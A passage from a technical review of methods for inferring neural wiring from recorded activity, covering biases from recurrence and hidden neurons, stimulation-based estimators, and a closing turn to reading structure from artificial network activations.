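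This helps explain why Das and Fiete's result differs from more encouraging ones. Allier and colleagues recovered a million weights from a densely connected network, but their model had the same form as the simulator. Zaytsev and colleagues' GLM tolerated the wrong spiking mechanism, but probably because their network had no large shared fluctuations for the mismatch to act on. *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of mismatch. It simulated 40 sparsely connected integrate-and-fire neurons, each with its own external input, and recorded all of them. A statistical model fitted to these recordings recovered part of the wiring, even though it lacked several of the simulation's mechanisms.

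The three-neuron example simplifies the ring by holding the unexplained share at 5 percent, whereas feedback would change the timing of A's activity and therefore how well the model fits it. It also puts the shared fluctuation in one neuron, while in the ring the fluctuation belongs to the whole pattern. In both cases, the error arises because a model that explains nearly all of a very large shared signal can still leave more of it unexplained than the signal from a real synapse.

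### Sampling after a suppressive input

As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose briefly suppressing the network with an inhibitory input, releasing it, and using only the activity recorded shortly afterwards, before the network returns to its usual patterns. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* describes the input as low-dimensional, meaning that it acts on the population in a simple, coarse way. The experimenter doesn't need to stimulate chosen neurons individually and track the effect of each one.

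The three-neuron circuit shows why this could work. Just after the release, A's new fluctuations have reached B and C but have not yet gone around A's feedback loop, so A's variance is 1 instead of 100. The table compares the real connection from A to B with the false one between B and C. The partial correlations use the same imperfect model as before, and the plain correlations use the recorded activity directly.

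| Measure | A and B (synapse) | B and C (no synapse) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, steady state | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Plain correlation, steady state | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Plain correlation, just after release | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Partial correlation, just after release | 0.40 | 0.01 |

In the steady state, neither measure is useful. Plain correlation is close to 1 for both pairs, and partial correlation ranks them in the wrong order. Just after the release, plain correlation is enough to tell the real connection from the false one. This kind of comparison is behind the paper's claim, quoted by Medical Xpress, that simple correlation on enough out-of-equilibrium data could give much better estimates than sophisticated algorithms on equilibrium data. That doesn't make plain correlation the better method on the same data. In this circuit, partial correlation improves even more after the release,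 because the same 5 percent error applies to a much smaller signal.

The same reasoning applies to a whole network. Each successive term in the series I + W + W² + W³ + … involves one more synapse and so takes longer to build up. Just after the release, only the first few terms have had time to contribute.

The advantage fades quickly. The plain correlation of B and C is 0.47 after one trip round A's feedback loop and 0.65 after two. The recording window must therefore be short, which limits the amount of data. If the experimenter suppressed the network once a second and used the 20 milliseconds after each release, an hour of recording would yield only 72 seconds of data. A neuron firing five times a second would contribute about 360 spikes, well below the 3,000 per neuron that the greedy transfer entropy method needed for a much easier circuit.

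While the suppression lasts, the effective weights are close to zero, so the activity contains almost no information about the wiring. When the suppression ends, all the neurons start firing again at about the same time, which creates a correlation between every pair. Because the experimenter controls when the suppression ends, a shift predictor could remove this correlation.

The Fiete Lab says only that the remedy could reduce the bias. The evidence comes from simulation, where the suppression can reach the whole circuit and stop instantly. Optogenetic inhibition in a living brain would stop more gradually and leave connected areas active, which could restore the old activity pattern before the recording window ends.

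### Grid cells and the attractor hypothesis

Grid cells show why this bias matters for real recordings. A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of the locations that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation. These lattices are shifted relative to each other, and the size of the shift between two cells' lattices is their phase difference.

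A leading explanation of grid cells is a continuous attractor network with Mexican-hat wiring. In this wiring, cells with similar phases excite each other, or inhibit each other less, and cells with more distant phases inhibit each other. If this explanation is right, connection strength should vary with phase difference.

Dunn, Mørreaunet and Roudi (2014), in *Correlations and functional connections in a population of grid cells*, looked for this relationship in recordings from two rats searching for food. One recording had 27 grid cells, most of them in three modules, and the other had 8 from a single module. The researchers used a kinetic Ising model, a simple kind of GLM. It divides time into bins of 10 milliseconds and sets S_i to +1 if neuron i fired in a bin and to −1 if it did not. The probability that neuron i fires in the next bin is

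exp(H_i) / (2 cosh H_i), where H_i = h_i + Σ_j J_ij S_j.

J_ij is the inferred coupling from neuron j to neuron i. The term h_i represents everything outside the recorded population. In the fuller versions of the model, it depends on the rat's location, head direction and the phase of the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in this part of the brain.

In three of the four modules, the couplings were positive between cells with similar phases and negative between cells with more distant phases. The fourth module had no positive couplings at small phase differences, possibly because few of its recorded cells had similar phases. The strongest couplings were between cells of the same module. Dunn and colleagues concluded that the cells form a local network whose functional connectivity supports a role for attractor dynamics.

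When they divided the data into random halves, the couplings within modules had a correlation of 0.70 between the halves, even in the full model. Adding the other 38 recorded cells hardly changed the couplings between grid cells. The phase relationship also held when they left out pairs recorded on the same electrode bundle, where software might have assigned spikes to the wrong cell.

These checks are good evidence that the couplings are not random noise, but they do not detect the bias that Das and Fiete described, because a systematic error is the same in both halves of a recording. Adding cells helps if the missing cells provided common input, but in Das and Fiete's simulations the error remained even with every cell recorded.

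In the same analysis, the couplings also depended on how well the model explained shared input. When Dunn and colleagues replaced a constant h_i with one that followed the rat's location, the couplings became significantly weaker. Adding theta made the couplings less positive between cells that prefer the same phase of the rhythm, and less negative between cells that prefer opposite phases. In each case, part of what had looked like a connection was a shared signal the simpler model had missed. The full model still has a memory of only one 10-millisecond bin, so it probably misses some shared signal too.

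The couplings fit the Mexican-hat wiring, but they also fit alternatives to it. If grid cells form an attractor network, the network is strongly recurrent, and estimators infer false connections from that kind of activity. Cells with similar phases would then appear to excite each other whether or not they have synapses between them. If grid cells do not form an attractor, an unrecorded input that depends on phase could produce the same pattern, as Dunn and colleagues point out.

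The sign of the couplings is especially uncertain. Experiments in brain slices had found that stellate cells, the main candidates for grid cells in one layer of this region, affect one another mostly through inhibition. Dunn and colleagues explain the excitatory couplings by noting that many of their cells probably came from deeper layers, where excitatory connections exist. Bias could also have produced these couplings. In the simulated ring, neighbours are active together even though all their connections are inhibitory, so an estimator that turns unexplained correlation into coupling would tend to infer excitation between them.

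The attractor hypothesis does not depend on these couplings alone. Khona and Fiete list tests of population activity rather than inferred synapses. The activity should stay close to a small set of states, return to that set after a disturbance, and remain stable there without an input that selects a particular state. Dunn and colleagues cite related evidence that the firing patterns of grid cells stay more stable relative to one another than relative to the environment, especially in unfamiliar places. These observations support attractor dynamics but do not show which wiring produces them. Khona and Fiete's account allows either local excitation or local disinhibition.

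### A graph network on the same ring

Yoon's study, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tests whether a more flexible model can avoid the false connections. The model is a graph neural network with two parts. One part compresses each neuron's whole spike train into a short list of numbers, then estimates a weight w_ij from the lists for neurons i and j. The other part uses these weights to predict the next spikes. Each neuron receives a message from every other neuron, multiplied by the corresponding weight, and a recurrent unit combines the messages with a memory of earlier activity. Training adjusts both parts to improve the prediction, without using the true weights.

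Yoon compared the model with a GLM on eight minutes of activity from all 100 neurons of the ring, using the normalized error from Das and Fiete's paper. This error is the overall size of the difference between the true and inferred weight matrices, divided by the overall size of the true one. It is 0 for a perfect result and 1 for an inferred matrix of zeros.

| Simulated ring | GLM error | Graph network error |
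|---|---|---|
| Several bumps, no external signal | 0.244 | 0.061 |
| Several bumps, external signal | 0.259 | 0.073 |
| One bump, external signal | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The GLM's weight profile had extra dips at distances where the true weights are weak or absent. The graph network mostly removed them and cut the error by about 75 percent in the first test. Two other methods, which look for groups of neurons that are active together, had errors of 0.76 to 0.79, so they were not much better than reporting no connections.

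The last row uses a different weight profile, with local excitation and broad inhibition. This profile produces a single bump of activity, so fewer unconnected neurons are active together. The GLM's error fell by half, which fits Das and Fiete's account, although the comparison changes the wiring as well as the correlations.

Yoon also generated spikes with a second model, in which each neuron fires at random at a rate that rises in proportion to its input above a threshold. This model is close to a GLM, but the GLM's error was almost unchanged, at 0.238. The GLM's firing rate, unlike the simulation's, rises exponentially with its input. The GLM also used only the last 20 milliseconds of spikes, while the effect of a spike in the simulation decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so about 13.5 percent of each spike's total effect falls outside the GLM's window. The graph network's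 recurrent unit can retain information about earlier activity, so some of its advantage may come from a longer memory. Fitting a GLM with a longer window would have shown how much.

A flexible architecture isn't enough by itself. According to Yoon, another recent model, NetFormer, was far less accurate on the same benchmark. Much like the transformer that Kodama and Loparo tested, NetFormer calculates attention weights between neurons at every time step and treats them as connections.

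When an external signal steered the bumps around the ring, the graph network's spike predictions improved from 0.882 to 0.916 bits per spike, but its connectivity error rose slightly. Yoon suggests that the external signal determined more of the spike timing, so the recurrent weights had less influence on it.

The scoring and the model both suit the ring. Before calculating the error, Yoon shifts the rows of the inferred matrix into alignment and rescales it to match the true profile. The rescaling is reasonable because the data don't determine the overall scale, but the score then measures the shape of the weight profile and not the absolute strengths. The model also assumes that the connection from i to j has the same weight as the one from j to i. This is true of the ring but cannot be true where an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, because Dale's law gives their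 two synapses opposite signs.

Yoon then applied the method to 19 head direction cells from a mouse, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular direction. Theorists have long proposed that these cells form a ring attractor, and the inferred profile had the local excitation and surrounding inhibition that this theory predicts. However, the true wiring of these cells is unknown, so the result cannot be checked against it. The sign is also uncertain because, as in Allier and colleagues' model, reversing the signs of both the weights and the learned messages leaves the prediction unchanged. Comparison with the true profile can settle the sign only in the simulations.

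The graph network's results are good evidence that reducing model mismatch reduces false connections, as Das and Fiete's explanation predicts. They don't show that the problem is solved for living tissue, where the mismatch is larger and unknown. Yoon acknowledges that different circuits can produce similar activity and does not claim that the inferred circuit is the only one consistent with the spikes.

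### What high-frequency correlations can offer

Wakhloo and Mizera's high-frequency estimator requires no formula for how neurons turn input into spikes, so it avoids one of the main sources of model mismatch. It also relies on fast correlations, whereas a drifting bump pattern changes slowly.

Suppose the pattern's fluctuations last about a second and their power falls with the square of the frequency. At 100 cycles per second, their power would be about 400,000 times weaker than at very low frequencies. The effective weight of a direct synapse onto an integrate-and-fire neuron begins to decline at about 8 cycles per second, and at 100 it would be only about 44 times weaker. The false correlation from the pattern would therefore almost vanish at a frequency where the synapse is still detectable. Wakhloo and Mizera derive a similar result for shared input from outside the network, whose contribution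 to the correlations shrinks as ω^−2p, compared with ω^−p for a direct synapse.

This makes the estimator promising for strongly recurrent networks, but no one has proved that it works in Das and Fiete's strong regime. The derivation does not cover a ring network that forms bumps of activity, although Wakhloo and Mizera suspect that slow patterns do no harm and say they are extending the theory to such networks.

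Slow drift may not fully explain the errors, because a bump also changes how the neurons respond. A neuron inside a bump is close to threshold and has a high gain, while one between bumps barely responds to input. The effective weights therefore change as the pattern drifts, and a single estimate from a long recording averages over many positions. Neurons about ten places apart have the strongest connections in the ring, but they are rarely active together, so the recording contains little direct evidence of how one affects the other.

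The simulated ring may also violate a more technical condition. The derivation requires p to be greater than 1, which means that the effect of a synapse must decline fast enough at high frequencies. In the ring, p = 1 because a spike changes the target's input immediately, the effect decays exponentially, and the target responds without further smoothing. Integrate-and-fire neurons would make a fairer test because their membranes also smooth the input, which gives p = 1.5. Simulating a ring of these neurons with r increased from weak to strong would show at what value of r, if any, the estimator begins to produce connections between neurons in different bumps.

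## Unrecorded neurons, and what stimulation adds

Nearly all the simulated tests so far gave the estimator the activity of every neuron. In a mouse or a monkey, experimenters record a tiny fraction of the circuit, and an estimator can account for common input only if it comes from recorded neurons. For a linear circuit, one can calculate exactly how the unrecorded neurons change the apparent wiring.

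### Eliminating the hidden neurons

Label the recorded neurons o, for observed, and the rest h, for hidden. The weight matrix then splits into four blocks. W_oo contains the connections among recorded neurons, W_hh those among hidden neurons, W_ho those from recorded to hidden neurons, and W_oh those from hidden to recorded neurons. The linear model x = Wx + noise becomes two equations:

x_o = W_oo x_o + W_oh x_h + noise_o

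x_h = W_ho x_o + W_hh x_h + noise_h.

Solving the second equation for x_h gives x_h = (I − W_hh)⁻¹ (W_ho x_o + noise_h). Putting this into the first equation leaves an equation for the recorded neurons alone, x_o = W_eff x_o + noise_eff, with

W_eff = W_oo + W_oh (I − W_hh)⁻¹ W_ho

noise_eff = noise_o + W_oh (I − W_hh)⁻¹ noise_h.

The recorded neurons therefore behave like a smaller linear circuit with different weights and different noise. As before, the inverse expands into a series, so the extra term in W_eff sums over every path that leaves a recorded neuron, passes only through hidden neurons, and ends at a recorded one.

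Suppose B excites a hidden neuron H and H excites C, both with weight 0.5, and B has no synapse onto C. The apparent weight from B to C is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If H also excites itself with weight 0.8, the apparent weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and becomes 1.25, which is larger than any synaptic weight on the path. If H inhibited C instead, B would appear to inhibit C although all of B's synapses are excitatory. A hidden path can also cancel a real synapse of the opposite sign.

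Timing helps distinguish direct synapses from indirect effects. If every synapse takes one time step, a direct synapse from B would affect C after one step, while the indirect effect of 1.25 is spread over later steps, with 0.25 after two, 0.2 after three, 0.16 after four, and so on. This is part of why Wakhloo and Mizera's high-frequency estimator could work with only 200 of 1,000 neurons recorded.

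Hidden neurons also make the noise correlated. Suppose H excites both B and C with weight 0.5 and receives nothing from either. No directed path runs between B and C, so W_eff contains no link between them. But if H excites itself with weight 0.8 and each neuron's own noise has a variance of 1, H has a variance of 25. B and C then have a covariance of 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 and a variance of 7.25 each, so their correlation is 0.86. Partial correlation can't remove this correlation because H wasn't recorded. An estimator that assumes each neuron's noise is independent has to attribute it to a synapse between B and C.

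### Spiking networks

Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived a similar formula for networks of GLM neurons. Eliminating hidden spiking neurons exactly is intractable, so they replaced the hidden neurons' input with its average given the recorded neurons' spikes. The effective interaction between two recorded neurons is again the true one plus a term for each path through hidden neurons. Each term is the product of the synaptic strengths along the path and the gains of the hidden neurons on it, so a hidden neuron that barely responds to input contributes almost nothing.

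A path through unrecorded neurons can change the time course of an apparent interaction as well as its size. In one circuit, a neuron excites a target and also excites an inhibitory neuron that inhibits the same target. If nobody records the inhibitory neuron, the first neuron appears to excite the target briefly and then inhibit it.

In large networks, the effect of hidden neurons depends on how strong the synapses are. Brinkman and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons with 20 percent of the possible connections present, so each neuron had about 200 inputs. If the typical weight is proportional to 1/200, the effect is negligible, even when nearly all neurons are hidden. If it is proportional to 1/√200, which is about 14 times larger, hidden neurons distort the weights by up to about half the weights' standard deviation. Brinkman and colleagues cite experiments on cultured tissue that fit the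 stronger scaling better.

With strong synapses, the distortion depends on the fraction of neurons recorded, f, and not on their number. Brinkman and colleagues give an approximate formula that counts only the shorter hidden paths:

distortion ≈ a(1 + 1.5a²), where a = gJ√(1 − f).

Here J sets the strength of the synapses and g is the hidden neurons' baseline gain. With the strongest synapses they simulated, gJ is about 0.37, and the formula gives a distortion of 0.44 when 1 percent of the neurons (ten) are recorded, 0.29 when half (500) are, and 0.12 when 90 percent are. Recording 500 neurons instead of ten removes only about a third of the distortion.

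A distortion of 0.5 is less serious than it sounds for finding which neurons connect, because it is measured against the standard deviation across all pairs, including the 80 percent with no synapse. Compared with the real synapses alone, the distortion is 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.22. If both the real weights and the distortions follow bell curves, keeping only links stronger than half a typical synapse would give a recall of about 0.63 and a precision of about 0.86.

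That estimate is a best case because Brinkman and colleagues assumed that the experimenter could measure the effective interactions without error, and they ignored the correlated noise. Their networks also had little feedback (the largest effective eigenvalue was only about 0.4). In a strongly recurrent network, (I − W_hh)⁻¹ would be much larger, as in the example of H exciting itself.

Even in these networks, the effective wiring was dense although the true wiring was sparse, because in a large random network some path through unrecorded neurons connects almost every pair. Estimating a circuit's density from the number of nonzero effective links would therefore greatly overstate it.

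### Different circuits, same recording

A recording of B and C cannot show how strongly B excites the hidden neuron H. Making that synapse ten times as strong, H's noise ten times as large, and H's synapse onto C a tenth as strong would leave the activity of B and C unchanged. Brinkman and colleagues found a less obvious example, in which a hidden neuron with a recovery period after each spike had almost the same effect as one that had no recovery period but was inhibited by a second hidden neuron. For linear networks, *Identifying Network Structure of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) shows how to calculate the worst case, meaning the wiring that differs most from the true wiring but still fits the partial measurements.

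The ambiguity can lead to the wrong explanation of how a circuit works. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found this with two simulated circuits that add up an input over time (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*). One was a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity sustains itself through feedback. The other was a chain, in which each pattern of activity triggers the next and none sustains itself. They recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five internal variables.

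Both fits were excellent, and both fitted models were line attractors. In each, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, far above the factor of two that earlier studies had accepted as evidence of an attractor. These attractors were an error. A chain of five variables is too short to hold a memory for that long, so the fits could match the slow activity only with strong feedback.

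Qian and colleagues analysed linear networks driven by noise and found that recording only some of the neurons could make a fitted model show an attractor that the circuit lacked, even with unlimited recording time. This could happen when the circuit was a chain, but not when the true connections were symmetric, as in an idealised line attractor. Finding an attractor in a model fitted to a few head direction or grid cells is therefore weak evidence that the animal's circuit contains one. Qian and colleagues recommend perturbing the activity directly to check.

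Adding unrecorded neurons to the fitted model helps to some extent. *Fitting summary statistics of neural data with a differentiable spiking network simulator* (2021) describes a test on a simulated network of 500 neurons, 69 of them visible. A model with hidden neurons recovered the connectivity with an R² of 0.55, more accurately than models without them. Requiring the model to match the visible neurons' average responses and their noise correlations (the shared variability that remains after subtracting those responses) raised the R² to 0.63. The number of hidden neurons in the fitted model did not have to be correct. Ten were enough to avoid the worst failure, though more gave substantially better results.

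The best version of this model reproduced the noise correlations almost perfectly (R² = 0.97) but still got much of the wiring wrong, even though its neurons followed the same equations as the simulated ones.

### Combining partial recordings

Often an experimenter can record any neuron in a small circuit, just not all of them at once. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, uses the fact that a covariance involves only two neurons. If every pair appears together in at least one session, the experimenter can fill in the whole covariance matrix piece by piece. The estimator is

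W = cov(x_next, x) × cov(x, x)⁻¹,

where x_next is the activity one time step later. The inverse explains away common input from all the neurons, although no session included all of them. A refinement step then removes self-connections, negative weights, and links between neurons whose covariance at the same instant is larger than their covariance one step apart.

Simeon tested this on simulated networks of up to 30 neurons with only excitatory connections. The error is the root-mean-square difference between a true and an inferred weight:

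| Neurons | Recorded in each session | Time steps | Error after refinement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 100% | 900 | 0.094 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 66% | 900 | 0.094 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 33% | 900 | 0.307 | 0.54 |

The chance baseline is too easy to beat. The weights have to be small to keep the activity from growing without limit, so a matrix of zeros would have a low error. If each of 12 neurons has three inputs that add up to 1, that error would be 0.17, and with a single input of weight 1 per neuron it would be only 0.29. The method probably recovered much of the wiring when each session covered two thirds of the neurons, since true and inferred weights had a correlation of 0.90 in one configuration. With a third of the neurons per session, the inferred matrix may have been no better than a matrix of zeros. Simeon did not compare the method with a GLM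 or any other established estimator.

The number of sessions needed also grows quickly as coverage falls. If each neuron has probability p of being in a session, then by Simeon's bound, ln(N²/δ)/p² sessions are enough to keep the risk of missing any pair below δ. For 1,000 neurons, with 200 in each session and a 5 percent risk, that is about 420 sessions. Neurons that appear in no session remain hidden, and the earlier points about W_eff still apply to them.

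Knowing the wiring makes it much easier to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, simulated a "teacher" network and trained a "student" network to match the activity of some of its neurons. The student had the teacher's connections but not its single-neuron properties, such as gains. The study used several teachers, two of them based on fly connectomes. After training on a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the unrecorded activity.

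A network of 1,000 neurons has 999,000 possible connections. If the wiring is given and each neuron has an unknown gain and baseline, only 2,000 unknowns remain. Inferring wiring from activity is the harder problem, and most experimenters face it.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Simeon's networks also show why stimulation helps. An internal rhythm drove them, so without stimulation the neurons went through only a few patterns of activity. This made the covariance matrix nearly impossible to invert, and the error exceeded 4 when two thirds or more of the neurons were recorded. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03, but very strong stimulation increased it again.

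Stimulation has a more basic advantage if the experimenter tracks its effects, because it can separate B's effect on C from hidden common input. In optogenetics, experimenters give neurons a light-sensitive protein (an opsin) and control their activity with light. If they time the light at random, it is unrelated to whatever else is driving the circuit. Hidden common input still moves B and C together, but it averages out when they compare trials with and without stimulation of B, which leaves B's effect on C.

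Stimulation avoids the false connection in the last section's small circuit, where an imperfect model of A left B and C with a high partial correlation. Stimulating B does not affect C, because no path leads from B to C, so the experimenter does not need a model of A.

But stimulation measures every path from the stimulated neuron, direct or not. Suppose A excites B and B excites C, each with weight 0.5. Pushing A up by one unit raises B by 0.5 and C by 0.25, though A has no synapse onto C. Repeating this for each neuron gives the response matrix R, whose entry R_ij is the change in neuron i per unit push to neuron j:

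| Change in | Push A | Push B | Push C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the linear model, a push s gives x = Wx + noise + s, so the average response is (I − W)⁻¹ s. R is therefore (I − W)⁻¹, and

W = I − R⁻¹.

For the chain, the inversion subtracts the part of C's response to A that travels through B. This correctly gives a direct connection from A to C of 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 and leaves the two real synapses at 0.5.

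Wakhloo and Mizera show that nonlinear spiking networks obey nearly the same equation, R = (I − V)⁻¹Σ, at each frequency of the activity. Σ is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' effective gains, and the network has to be in the stationary, asynchronous state their theory requires. If no neuron connects to itself, the gains cancel, and

V_ij = −(R⁻¹)_ij / (R⁻¹)_ii.

Dividing by the diagonal entry also cancels differences in how strongly the light drives each neuron, so the experimenter does not have to calibrate the light cell by cell.

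The formula requires the experimenter to stimulate and record every neuron, using pushes small enough that the responses stay proportional to them. If some neurons are missing, only the block of R for the recorded neurons is available. Inverting that block gives I − W_eff, where W_eff is the same matrix derived at the start of this section. In the chain with B unrecorded, A appears to have a synapse of 0.25 onto C. Stimulation thus removes the correlated noise that hidden neurons cause, but not the false connections that appear when signals pass through them.

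This also makes it harder to compare the worm's signal propagation atlas with its anatomy. The responses to stimulation that Randi and colleagues measured include the effects of indirect paths, so their experiments with mutant worms matter because a response between two neurons with no synapse is not by itself evidence of extrasynaptic signalling.

### Stimulating several neurons at once

Stimulating neurons one by one is slow. In the chain, C's activity has a variance of about 1.3, so measuring its response to a unit push with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 525 trials. At five trials a second, 1,000 neurons would take 29 hours.

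Two-photon holographic stimulation shapes laser light to stimulate chosen groups of neurons together. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) describes several ways to work out individual connections from group responses. Compressed sensing assumes that connections are sparse. Each trial measures the summed effect of one group on each recorded neuron, and an algorithm then searches for the smallest set of connections that explains all the sums. If each neuron receives only a few connections, this can take far fewer trials than there are neurons to test. Noisy group testing also stimulates neurons in groups, but tests only whether each connection exists. Other methods assume that the response matrix has a simple overall structure, or choose each new group using earlier results.

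Many laboratories use cheaper one-photon light from an optical fibre, which hits neurons indiscriminately. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) calculates that total activation is greater half a millimetre from the fibre than a tenth of a millimetre away. The light weakens roughly with the square of the distance, but the number of neurons at that distance grows with the square. Opsins also respond less than proportionally to bright light, so dim light is more effective than its intensity suggests.

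If a light pulse makes A and B fire together and only B excites C, C also tends to fire after A. Lepperød and colleagues addressed this problem with instrumental variables, a method from economics. An instrument affects the suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is unrelated to the other influences on the outcome. The laser pulse isn't a valid instrument because it affects C through every neuron it hits. Lepperød and colleagues instead used the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike when a neuron can't fire again. If A happened to fire just before the pulse, the light can't make it fire, while the other neurons respond as usual.

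Divide the pulses into two groups, those where the sender was free to respond and those where it was refractory because it had just fired. In each group, let x be the share of pulses to which the sender responded and y the share after which the receiver fired. The estimate of the sender's influence is

β = (y_free − y_refractory) / (x_free − x_refractory).

The numerator measures how much the receiver loses when the sender can't respond, and the denominator measures how often the sender would have responded.

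Suppose the network is excitable for half of the pulses. A and B each respond with probability 0.9 to those pulses and 0.1 to the others. C fires with probability 0.45 if B fired and 0.05 if not. Comparing trials in which A did and didn't respond gives A an apparent influence of 0.26 on C, because B is more likely to have responded when A did. Using refractoriness as the instrument avoids this error. When A is refractory, B and C fire as often as before, so β is 0. When B is refractory, C's firing probability falls from 0.25 to 0.05. B would have responded half of the time, so β is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is B's true effect on C.

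The example assumes that refractory moments occur at random, but a neuron is more likely to have just fired when the whole network is active. Lepperød and colleagues reduced this bias with another method from economics, difference in differences, which takes the activity in each response window and subtracts the activity in the window just before it.

The simulated circuit of A, B and C received excitatory and inhibitory background input that fluctuated over about ten milliseconds. Cross-correlation and plain regression both gave A an influence on C. Using the instrument alone gave the correct influence for B but a slight negative one for A, and adding difference in differences brought A's estimate close to zero. In networks of 200 neurons with five stimulated, the combined method was generally better than cross-correlation and regression at detecting excitatory connections and measuring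 their strength.

The combined method needed about a million pulses to converge, or about 14 hours of continuous stimulation with pulses about 50 milliseconds apart. It needed so many because a neuron firing ten times a second fires in the two milliseconds before a pulse only 2 percent of the time, so the instrument has an effect in about 20,000 of a million pulses. Errors grew with the share of neurons stimulated, and regression with difference in differences was more accurate for inhibitory connections.

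Lepperød and colleagues conclude that the method suits small or sparse systems, or experiments that stimulate only about ten neurons, rather than densely stimulated mammalian cortex. They found no suitable recordings from living tissue to test it on. They set out to estimate the total effect of an extra spike, including its effect through other neurons, but they took the true values from a simulation of two neurons, which has no paths through a third. Some of the measured error may therefore be real indirect influence.

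### A simulated fly brain

The laser can itself be an instrument if the experimenter controls each stimulated neuron separately. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using it to measure how strongly each neuron in a fly's brain affects the others, which they call the effectome. Their model advances in steps of one millisecond:

r_t = W r_{t−1} + W_L L_t + noise.

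Here r_t is the activity of all the neurons, L_t is the randomly varying power of the lasers, and W_L describes how strongly each laser drives each neuron. The estimate takes two steps:

1. Measure how the stimulated neuron's activity covaries with the laser in the same millisecond. This gives the laser's effect on that neuron.
2. Measure how another neuron's activity covaries with the laser one millisecond later. This gives the laser's effect multiplied by the synaptic weight.

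Dividing the second covariance by the first gives the weight. If the laser moves neuron X by 2 units and neuron Y by 0.5 units a millisecond later, the weight from X to Y is 0.25. Hidden common input does not bias the result, because the noise can be correlated in any way across neurons and time as long as it is independent of the laser. In a simulation of two unconnected neurons with a shared slow drift, ordinary regression converged on a false connection as the recording got longer, while the laser-based estimate converged on zero.

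Indirect paths are excluded as well, because a signal that passes through a third neuron takes at least two steps. Pospisil and colleagues therefore don't have to record the whole circuit, which the response matrix method requires. They do have to know how long a signal takes to cross a synapse, and record fast enough to tell whether it has crossed one or two. A calcium recording at 50 frames a second would put many synaptic steps into each frame.

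They tested the estimator on a linear simulation of all 121,327 connected neurons in the fly connectome, with weights proportional to the number of synapses and signs taken from the predicted neurotransmitters. They stimulated one neuron and recorded the whole brain. The estimates were right on average but very noisy. Only about 0.01 percent of neuron pairs in the fly brain are connected, or about 12 targets per neuron, so small random errors on more than 100,000 absent connections outweighed the real ones. Even with the longest simulated recording, the estimated weights were no more accurate than assuming every weight was zero.

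Pospisil and colleagues then used the connectome as a prior, an initial estimate that the data can change. The prior's average for each weight was proportional to the signed synapse count. Its variance was small where there was no synapse and larger where there were many, so the estimate could depart from the synapse count more easily where neurons were connected. This reduced the error at least tenfold at every recording length, and with the longest recordings the estimates explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the true weights.

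The test favoured the prior, though, because Pospisil and colleagues drew the true weights at random from it. The synapse counts were therefore right on average, and absent synapses had exactly zero effect. In a living fly, chemicals that travel outside the synapses could let unconnected neurons influence each other, and the prior would push the estimates of those influences towards zero. In further simulations, the estimator still converged when the prior was completely wrong, given enough data. Pospisil and colleagues also set the laser's power to ten times that of the noise and tuned other unknown settings by hand to get reasonably fast convergence. They warn that it can be much slower, especially when the laser has little effect.

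In a more realistic simulation with spikes and nonlinear synapses, the estimates converged on the Jacobian for the circuit's current state. The estimated weights would therefore differ between, say, a resting and a walking fly. Pospisil and colleagues recommend using as little light as possible, because stronger stimulation averages over more states.

Since nobody can stimulate every neuron independently, they also looked for the neurons worth measuring first. They treated the signed synapse counts as W and calculated its leading eigenvectors, the patterns of activity that the wiring sustains most strongly. On average, about 50 neurons accounted for most of each of the top ten patterns. One of these groups matched a circuit already proposed for comparing motion seen by the two eyes. This match is encouraging, but the ranking assumes that synapse counts are a good guide to connection strength,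 which the experiments are supposed to test.

The experiment requires selecting a sparse set of neurons, recording their voltages, stimulating them independently at the speed of synapses, and matching each one to its counterpart in the connectome. Pospisil and colleagues say that the technology for each step exists, but that nobody has yet combined the steps in a fly.

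## Reading causal structure from the activations of artificial networks

An artificial neural network is far easier to study than a brain because anyone with its weights file can read every weight, record every unit on any input, and set any activation to any value. Researchers still often work from the activations, with methods similar to those used on living tissue, such as mapping correlations and manipulating single units.

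### Why known weights are not enough

In the simplest artificial networks, units form layers, and each unit adds up the activations of the layer below:

y_i = f(Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i).

The bias b_i is a constant, and f is usually nonlinear. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The gain of a unit is the slope of f, so with ReLU the effective weight V_ij equals W_ij when unit i is active and zero when it is silent. A researcher can compute V exactly for any input.

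Inferring these weights from activations would also be easy. If the layer below has N units, recording their activations and the sum inside unit i for N + 1 sufficiently different inputs gives N + 1 noise-free equations, which determine the N weights and the bias. But this is pointless because the file already contains these values.

It is harder to find out which computations the weights carry out. A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both read from and add to the same list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, this list has 5,120 entries.

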